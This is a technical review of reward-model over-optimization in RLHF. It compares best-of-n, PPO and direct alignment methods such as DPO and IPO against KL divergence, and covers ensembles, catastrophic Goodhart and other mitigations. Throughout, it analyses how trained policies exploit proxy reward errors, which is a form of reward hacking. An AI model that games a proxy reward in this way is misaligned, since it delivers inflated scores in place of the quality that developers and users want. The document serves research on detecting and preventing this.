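Human labelers sometimes contradict themselves, whereas the gold model's labels in that experiment were always consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on crowdworkers' preferences, then had crowdworkers compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The LLaMA model's win rate rose and then fell as n or the number of PPO steps increased.

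They plotted win rate against proxy reward, so the plot doesn't show the KL at which PPO peaks, but the KL for best-of-n can be calculated from n. The reference policy won 44 percent of comparisons, best-of-16 (1.8 nats) won 51 percent and best-of-1,024 (5.9 nats) won 50.7 percent. The difference between the two best-of-n results is well within the standard error of nearly two points on each win rate. PPO won 55 percent, which is consistent with a higher peak for PPO. However, they sampled from the PPO model at temperature 0.7 and from best-of-n at 1.0, which may account for some of the difference.

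The peak disappeared when Dubois and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt as both labeler and judge. It returned when they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. One label disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulation and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner. If so, quality probably peaks earlier with real preference data than Gao and colleagues' results with clean labels would suggest.

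Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the gold-model experiment with open models and tested the effect of label noise. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies on clean labels and on labels of which 25 percent were wrong. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimization in this range was hard to observe with clean labels but clear with noisy ones.

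PPO also over-optimized, in runs of 3,000 steps that mostly stayed below 150 on the KL axis. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated KL as the average of half the squared log-ratio, but their formula doesn't specify whether the ratio is for whole answers or single tokens. If they applied it to whole answers, a reading of 150 means a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. If they applied it to each token and added up the results, the reading could be close to the true KL. They warn that the PPO and best-of-n scales differ, and I would not take a peak KL for PPO from these charts.

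The paper mainly tests a remedy, an ensemble of five reward models that differ only in their random seeds. With best-of-n, using the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, eliminated over-optimization within the tested range. A plain average did not eliminate it when labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold reward, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With PPO, the lowest score and the penalized average reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably, as one would expect if a strong penalty stops the policy well short of its peak.

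Coste and colleagues also found that validation loss poorly predicts where an individual reward model will fail. Gao and colleagues had reported weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust under best-of-1,000, regardless of their size and amount of data. But among the five seeds of the 44-million-parameter model, the one with the highest loss did not over-optimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

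### The judge can hide the peak

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used human preference data and much larger families of reward models, with 25 per task at each of three sizes, made by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. They object to tracing a curve from the checkpoints of one PPO run because an unfinished run may fall short of the best reward available at its KL, so they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. They evaluated the policies mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

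Best-of-n showed no peak, but it was tested only at small KL divergences. The experiments on Reddit summaries stopped at n = 64, which is 3.2 nats. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the selected summaries' score under the model that selected them rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models from other pretraining seeds scored the same summaries at 2.35, so the selecting model was already overrating them while quality was still rising.

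PPO reached much higher KLs, and the peaks appeared there. These are the judge's scores for Reddit summaries when PPO used a single reward model. A weaker penalty means a higher KL.

| KL penalty | 220M proxy | 770M proxy | 3B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | **−0.40** | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | **1.51** | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | **1.73** |

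The best penalty gets weaker as the proxy grows, and with the largest proxy quality doesn't decline in this range. The peak therefore moves outward with human preference data, as it did in the gold-model experiments. Best-of-64 scored −0.24, 0.28 and 0.59 with the three proxy sizes. It beat PPO at every penalty with the smallest proxy, but PPO's best score was far higher with the two larger ones.

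Ensembles with different pretraining seeds moved the peak to a higher KL divergence. Averaging five 770-million-parameter models removed the downturn, but averaging five of the smallest models did not. The 770-million-parameter ensemble scored 1.85 at a penalty of 0.03 and 2.04 at 0.01.

The result for the largest proxy depended on the judge. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare answers, PPO's win rate fell at high KL even with 3-billion-parameter reward models. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the proxy can overestimate quality. Such a judge would also place the peak at too high a KL. The gold-model experiments avoid this problem only because they define true quality as the gold model's score.

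### Newer runs, and curves without a late peak

Retraining the reward model partway through is a natural way to postpone the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out what their PPO formula implies for k rounds, each with a fresh reward model and each covering a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far out, measured in the square root of the KL divergence. In the invented example, two rounds would give a peak gold reward of 2.96 at 218 nats instead of 1.48 at 55 nats. They expected this to break down for large k.

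Actual gains have been smaller. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round restarted from the reference policy. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

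Because each round restarts, the distances do not add up as the formula assumes. The variant closest to the formula continued each round from the previous policy, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, in line with the earlier results on data. But training on only the newest 1,000 instructions also clearly beat the first round, so new comparisons helped even when their number did not increase.

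Changing the penalty can also move the peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) introduces BSPO, which models the region where responses resemble the reward model's training data, instead of only limiting the distance from the reference policy. In tests with three sizes of proxy reward model, proxy and gold reward kept rising together, and BSPO avoided over-optimization at larger KLs than runs with an ordinary KL penalty. The 2022 PPO curve is therefore not a general limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve at a given KL.

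True quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n can use it without harm. The paper also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

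In one GRPO run, quality seems to fall from the start, or very nearly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that answered 42 of 84 held-out questions correctly after 15 training steps, 37 after 30 and 28 after 45. Over the same steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. If that KL is an average per token, as is common in GRPO software, a 300-token answer would be only about 2 nats from the reference policy at step 45. With 84 questions, the first drop could be chance, but the decline continued. On a separate set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and answered only 4 correctly that the original had got wrong.

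## Why do best-of-n and PPO differ at equal KL, and is KL a fair scale?

The most likely reason that best-of-n and PPO differ at equal KL is that some of PPO's KL comes from changes that do not raise the proxy reward, whereas all of best-of-n's KL comes from selecting for it. KL is a fair measure of how far a policy has moved, but it does not reliably show how hard a method has optimized the proxy.

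### Where the KL comes from

Best-of-n only chooses among the reference policy's own answers, and its KL grows like log n, so doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. PPO builds each update on the one before. In the unpenalized runs by Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the KL.

For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance. If every step moves the policy equally far in the same direction, the distance is proportional to the number of steps, and KL is proportional to the square of that number. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. KL's quadratic growth under PPO therefore suggests that successive updates mostly push the policy in the same direction, but it doesn't show that they push only toward higher reward.

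KL splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the two policies' distributions of proxy scores + average KL among answers with the same proxy score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this identity in a proof. The second part is zero for both best-of-n and the tilted policy, because each multiplies the probability of all answers with the same score by the same factor. In a PPO run it can be positive. Suppose the reference policy opens 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly!", the word does not affect the reward model's score, and PPO happens to make every answer open with it. This change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL, which equals the total for best-of-n at n of about 270.

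Gao and colleagues mention such changes as a possibility but do not measure how much of PPO's KL comes from them. Drift of this kind would shift PPO's curve to the right without changing its height, so it can't explain why PPO also reached a higher peak. The higher peak must come from which answers PPO favors among those with similar scores, or from how it spreads its answers over the range of scores. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

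Drift can also do harm, because training can break the correlation between proxy and gold reward that best-of-n selection preserves. A commenter on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a December 2022 forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), illustrated this with two correlated normal variables. If the proxy and gold rewards each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.5, best-of-1,000 raises the average proxy reward by 3.24 and the average gold reward by 1.62, at a KL of 5.9 nats. A training run could instead raise the proxy reward by the same 3.24 and leave the gold reward unchanged, at a similar KL of 7.0 nats. Real PPO runs are not this bad, since their gold reward does rise at first.

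PPO's limit on how much each update changes the policy further complicates the comparison, because it also slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. KL can understate optimization as well as overstate it, since a very small but well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially at a low KL.

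### Taking training out of the comparison

If training causes the gap, the gap should shrink when no policy is trained. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues described earlier comes close to testing this, because it compares best-of-n with the tilted policy, which is the policy penalized PPO aims for, without using PPO to reach it.

Their theory adds a second limit to the σ√(2K) given earlier, where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards. Besides the KL budget K, a policy's gain depends on the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. If any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p, no policy can gain more than

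σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

To see where the new part comes from, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, or take no gain if none beats the average. Call that best gain Z. On average at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, so for any positive t

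E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument also holds for noisy labels and for any way of fitting a proxy to them.

The practical advice is to set the KL budget near log(pM). If p were 0.001, 300,000 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats, and ten times as many would add only 2.3 nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized quantity, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to increase the budget with more data than for choosing its starting value.

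For the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that either method reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to ten such peaks. These are the R² values, where 1 is a perfect fit:

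| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7B | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4B | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

In the noisy condition, a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. The fits rule out growth in proportion to M, which reaches only 0.571 for the smallest proxy with clean labels. They are less decisive about square-root growth, because a line in log M fits that proxy almost as well with clean labels (0.990) and slightly better with noisy ones.

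The near-identical columns suggest that the difference between the two formulas matters little. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proposes best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with a random number of draws (one plus a Poisson variable). When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average reward. So a small change to best-of-n almost reproduces the policy that penalized PPO aims for.

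This makes training the most likely cause of the difference, but the evidence has gaps. Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and human labels to future work, and their result covers only the peaks. Both methods chose from the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so neither could exceed a KL of log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. PPO can peak at a much higher KL.

Their limit also levels off as K grows and never falls, so it explains why more optimization eventually stops helping, but not why it hurts.

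### Whether quality falls or levels off

Suppose we sort the reference policy's answers to a prompt by proxy score and write Q(u) for the average gold reward of answers at percentile u. The gold reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula to trace over-optimization to the top of the curve Q. At n = 64, nearly half of the returned answers come from the top 1 percent of scores. They prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If gold reward rises with proxy score across the whole range, drawing more samples never hurts. If gold reward turns down in the top thousandth of scores, the decline barely shows until n approaches a thousand.

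Khalaf and colleagues had earlier claimed something stronger, that for any bounded true reward V either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too strong. Take Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰. Since the average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), the gold reward is

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + ½ · n/(n + 100).

It rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 near n = 55, then climbs back toward 0.50. The single turn also requires that Q itself turn at most once.

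The proxy's error shapes the top of Q. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and that the gold reward is bounded. An extremely high score can then come from an excellent answer or a large error. With normal errors, each additional unit of error lowers the probability by a larger proportion than the last, so at very high scores an excellent answer becomes the better explanation. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially, each additional unit lowers it by the same proportion. With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential, that proportion shrinks toward zero, and an extreme score carries no information about quality.

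The last column of this table applies the theory to a reference policy that answers correctly half the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Proxy error | Quality as n grows | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising | 100% correct |
| Laplace, scale 1 | Rises, then levels off | 73% |
| Student-t (heavy-tailed) | Rises, then falls back to the start | 50% |
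| Normal, but larger on wrong answers | Can fall below the start | 0% |

Simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues with n up to 512 agree with this classification. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), the gold score fell at all six strengths of correlation between proxy and gold. With 30 degrees of freedom, it had not fallen by n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually will. A curve still rising at the largest tested n is therefore weak evidence about larger n. Best-of-n can also over-optimize a proxy with good average accuracy, as it did in one simulation with uneven error where the proxy ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

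If the error is independent of gold reward, the tilted policy's weight exp((gold + error)/β) factors into exp(gold/β) and exp(error/β), so the tilt acts on gold reward exactly as if the error were not there. The error adds to the KL without reducing quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if gold reward has no upper limit and both gold reward and error are light-tailed, average gold reward grows without limit as β shrinks.

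This fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for t above 1. A policy that produces answers with errors above 1,000 one percent of the time, instead of once in a billion, gains about 15 in average proxy reward at a KL of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 at 0.0003 nats. Neither gains any gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and show that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed error, at arbitrarily small KL. They don't show that training would find these policies, but if it did, no KL budget would prevent the problem.

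Best-of-n has some protection here because it uses only the order of the scores. In the same forum discussion, a commenter imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If all the sentences are equally likely under the reference policy, best-of-n at 1 nat (n of about 6) returns the adversarial sentence about six times in a million. The tilted policy at 1 nat returns it nearly 10 percent of the time. So the two methods can differ greatly at equal KL if the proxy makes rare, enormous errors. This difference favors best-of-n, but in the PPO experiments the quality of best-of-n peaked sooner.

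Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat, an open chat model, were close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence in 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy but gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so extreme errors may exist elsewhere.

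Light-tailed, independent errors should never make quality fall, but in practice it does fall. Kwa and colleagues explain this by arguing that the errors are not independent of quality. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its error varies only for middling answers. The highest scores then all belong to middling answers, and extreme selection gains nothing. The last row of the table works the same way, except that the worst answers have the noisiest scores.

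Gao and colleagues describe how such a link could arise. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favors answers so long that length no longer helps, and the reward model overrates those most. Kwa and colleagues also allow for another explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

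On real tasks, accuracy falls as n grows only in some cases. Gui, Shao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never clearly fell when the reward model received both question and answer. When one of the reward models received only the answer, accuracy on the harder benchmark peaked at n = 4 instead of 64, then dropped by 6 percentage points by n = 256. In public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, they found few falls, all in code generation. Those data had only 32 answers per prompt, or 2.5 nats, which is early to expect a fall.

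### Changing the score at a fixed KL

For any score without ties, the KL of best-of-n depends only on n. Replacing the score at fixed n therefore changes which answers best-of-n selects but not its KL, which gives a clean test of whether distance itself causes over-optimization.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran essentially this test. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error is large on unusual answers, where the reward model is least trustworthy, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward. They call this method caution. It is a form of pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of treating uncertain rewards as low.

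They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

| Test | Reward model only | Caution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
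| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

At n = 512 all three versions lie 5.2 nats from the reference policy, but their accuracy differs by almost 10 points on GSM8K and by 20 on BigBench-Hard, so KL distance alone doesn't determine how much quality is lost. The middle column shows that picking the most typical answer, without using a reward, beat the reward model on every benchmark. The reward model in this test may therefore be weak, and caution might help less with a better one.

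Another option is to keep the score and stop in time. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, converts proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the n at which the slope of V is zero:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

It can also tune best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n. One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the proxy made wrong for the top 5 percent of scores. For n of about 50 and above, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, with 44-million-parameter proxies trained on a gold model's labels, the tuned settings kept quality at its peak.

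HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of answers, and anyone who has those can also plot V and find its peak. Plotting is safer when Q changes direction several times, because a point with zero slope may be a minor peak or even a low point.

### Other scales

Chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average over the reference policy's answers of the squared probability ratio (π/π_ref)², minus 1. Aminian and colleagues use it to express coverage, meaning whether the reference policy gives enough probability to the answers that the tuned policy favors. Its appeal is a guarantee about the proxy's error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

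average error under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) · mean squared error under π_ref).

An experimenter can estimate the last factor from ordinary samples, so a limit on χ² limits how far the proxy can overrate the tuned policy. A limit on KL gives no such guarantee. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policies at 0.15 and 0.0003 nats look harmless by KL, but their χ² values are about 100,000 and 100 million, so KL is the wrong scale for judging this risk.

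Khalaf and colleagues list Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan among those who have proposed chi-squared divergence as a restraint in training. For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues use a related notion of coverage and keep the distribution of selected answers close to the reference policy. Yu and colleagues object that this is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including those the reward model judges correctly.

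χ² has serious drawbacks as a plotting axis. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so its logarithm is nearly the same curve as KL. For a trained policy, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), which exceeds 10²¹ at 50 nats. A few answers with huge probability ratios dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size will miss them. χ² also fails to remove drift, since using "Certainly!" in every answer would multiply 1 + χ² by 100.

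Win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the proxy, uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the proxy doesn't change it and no single very large score can dominate it. But it barely changes once n is large. Best-of-n wins 99.9 percent of comparisons at n = 1,000 and 99.998 percent at n = 60,000, and telling these apart takes tens of thousands of reference answers per prompt. Win rate works better on the vertical axis, as a measure of gold quality.

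The proxy reward is the most direct measure of optimization, since both methods try to raise it. In the forum discussion, one commenter cited Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depends on proxy reward in a similar way under both methods, which suggests that PPO is no worse than best-of-n. Another replied that at equal proxy reward the PPO policy has a much higher KL. A participant then suggested that an explicit KL penalty, which developers normally use, would remove the difference. Someone replied that in the same paper's runs with this penalty, PPO's KL at a given proxy reward was still well above that of best-of-n.

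Both observations are correct, and they fit the split of KL described above. At equal proxy reward, the PPO policy has changed in additional ways that its score doesn't reflect. Proxy reward is the better axis for measuring how far a method can optimize a given reward model before quality falls, while KL is better for measuring how much of the original model's behavior remains. Plotting results against both would show more than using only one.

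Proxy reward also has limits as a scale. Its units are specific to one reward model, so results from experiments with different proxies can't be compared directly. A KL penalty raised only the proxy reward at a given KL, so measuring by proxy reward makes a penalized run look more heavily optimized than it usefully is. DPO has no separate proxy, and although a reward model can score its answers, DPO never optimized that score. Despite its faults, KL is one of the few scales that an experimenter can compute for all three methods.

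## Do DPO and IPO over-optimize although they have no reward model?

Both methods over-optimize, but DPO does so more than IPO. As DPO training moves a model away from the reference policy, the model's answers usually improve and then get worse, much as they do under PPO. IPO ends at a lower KL for the same β, and its answers decline less. In the largest model tested, they hardly declined at all. Researchers disagree about whether to call this "over-optimization", since these methods have no separate score to exploit.

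### Hump-shaped curves for three losses

The broadest test comes from a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues on direct alignment algorithms. They took Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned them to summarize Reddit posts, and then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, which made 63 runs. Each run made a single pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints.

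For each checkpoint, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 Turbo compare them with the summaries in the dataset, in random order. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points, and each configuration had only one random seed, so a small dip on one curve could be noise. But the decline recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β, which is evidence that it is real.

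With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. The paper shows the peaks only on charts, without giving their KL values or win rates, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curves than for where they peak.

With a small β, which constrains KL only loosely, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their highest win rate after about 25 percent of the data. Win rates then fell while KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, an epoch is about 719 updates, so the best checkpoint came after about 180 updates, soon after the learning rate finished its 150-update warmup. The checkpoints are too far apart to place the peak exactly, but a developer who evaluated only the finished model would have missed it.

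The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. For the same β it reached a much higher KL than the larger models, and its quality started to fall almost immediately under all three losses. Gao and colleagues had found that under PPO the size of the policy hardly affects where quality peaks, whereas a larger reward model delays the peak. These findings are compatible because in a DAA the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

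Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends there. They did not test IPO here, so their evidence for IPO's milder decline comes from one task and one family of models.

### IPO and DPO on the KL axis

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and SLiC performed alike, while IPO generally reached lower KLs at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline.

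The loss functions suggest a partial explanation. Recall that z is β times the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. The slope of each loss determines how hard training pushes to widen that gap:

| z | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50β | 2β | β |
| 0.5 | 0.38β | β | β |
| 1 | 0.27β | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12β | −2β (narrows the gap) | 0 |

IPO widens the gap more strongly than DPO at first, but past z = 1 it narrows the gap, while DPO continues to widen it. Stopping at z = 1 is apparently not enough, because SLiC also does this and still behaved like DPO. Of the three, only IPO corrects pairs that overshoot, but the experiment doesn't isolate this as the cause of the difference.

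The comparison at equal β also depends on how the IPO loss is written, because β has a different meaning in Kruzhilov's version. At β = 0.01, the initial push is 0.02 in the version above and 100 in his. The RMSProp optimizer in the Pythia runs rescales its steps, which hides much of this difference, but comparing the two losses at the same measured KL is still safer.

On that basis, the case for IPO is less clear. If its 6.9-billion-parameter runs ended before the KL at which DPO starts to decline, they would look free of over-optimization only because their KL was too low. IPO did over-optimize in the 1-billion-parameter model, where KLs were much higher. Settling the question would require training the large model with IPO for longer, or with a smaller β, until its KL was well past the point where DPO peaks.

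A method that declines less may also have a lower peak. In Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, the experimenters tuned the settings of each method separately and compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions with an AI judge. These are win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length:

| Model | Before preference tuning | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
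| Llama-3 8B | 24.0 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 24.0 | 51.9 | 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 48.7 | 70.4 | 62.6 |

DPO beat IPO in three of the four settings, and both beat the starting model in all four. Because the results don't include KL divergences, they can't show which loss does better at a given KL. But they suffice to show that over-optimization need not ruin a model trained with a DAA if the developer chooses the settings and stopping point well.

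### The PPO formula fits, but so does a parabola

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves with the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO,

R = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL,

using the win rate as R. (Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty.) Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL. This sounds like evidence that PPO and DAAs obey a common law, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

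A quadratic in KL is nearly linear at first, whereas both formulas that fit better rise steeply and then bend. The fits are therefore evidence for a steep early rise, but are not evidence for the PPO formula in particular. A quadratic in d with no constant term is d(α − βd), the best-of-n formula. By this test, DAAs resemble best-of-n as much as PPO.

Sampling noise would make the two formulas hard to tell apart in any case. Suppose both peak at the same distance, with a win-rate gain of 20 points. At half that distance, the PPO formula predicts a gain of 16.9 points and the quadratic predicts 15.0. At one and a half times that distance, they predict 17.8 and 15.0. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of a single win rate. The formulas diverge clearly only well past the peak.

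The PPO formula also gives R = 0 at the reference policy. Gao and colleagues shifted their gold rewards to make this true, but an untuned model already wins some comparisons, and the formula has no constant term to account for that. So a good fit over the measured range is a poor basis for predicting results near the reference policy.

### Loss and accuracy don't reveal the turn

Developers would like to find the peak without paying for a judge. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rate with two measures that don't need one: the DAA loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning how often it ranks the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did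 not predict win rate. The results for the loss were similar.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains how the DPO loss can improve while answers get worse. The loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so a model can rank those better while shifting probability to bad answers that the dataset lacks. For example, if a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, from best to worst, and the dataset compares only A with B, the model can get better at ranking A above B while shifting probability to C.

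| | A | B | C | DPO loss (β = 1) | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Tuned model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 34% |

The loss more than halves because A used to be as likely as B and is now three times as likely. But the model now gives the worst answer 60 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, and its answers lose to its earlier ones about two times in three.

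Comparing losses between runs is even less reliable. As Kruzhilov points out, the DPO loss depends on β and the log-ratio gap only through their product. A gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and a gap of 100 nats at β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.31, though the second model has probably moved much further. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the answers a model generates.

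### Is a falling win rate a falling gold reward?

In the Pythia experiment, people labeled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's judgments differ from the labelers' preferences, continued training could lower a model's win rate even while bringing the model closer to what the labelers wanted.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this mismatch by using one gold reward model as both labeler and judge. They trained Llama-3.2 3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs, with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then fell as KL rose. The win rate also fell for two modified versions of DPO, one with a length penalty and one with an added supervised fine-tuning loss, but not for a third, χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty.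 So a mismatch between labeler and judge can't fully explain the decline.

Their own method, IS-DPO, weights the loss on each pair of answers by how much more or less likely the two have become since training began, up to a limit. If both are now a tenth as likely as under the reference policy, the pair counts for a hundredth as much. In practice these weights shrink during training, so the updates get smaller and the method acts like early stopping. At β = 0.01, IS-DPO settled at a KL of about 30 nats (√KL ≈ 5.5) without a decline, while the KL of ordinary DPO went well beyond that. Best-of-n would need about 30 trillion samples per prompt to reach 30 nats.

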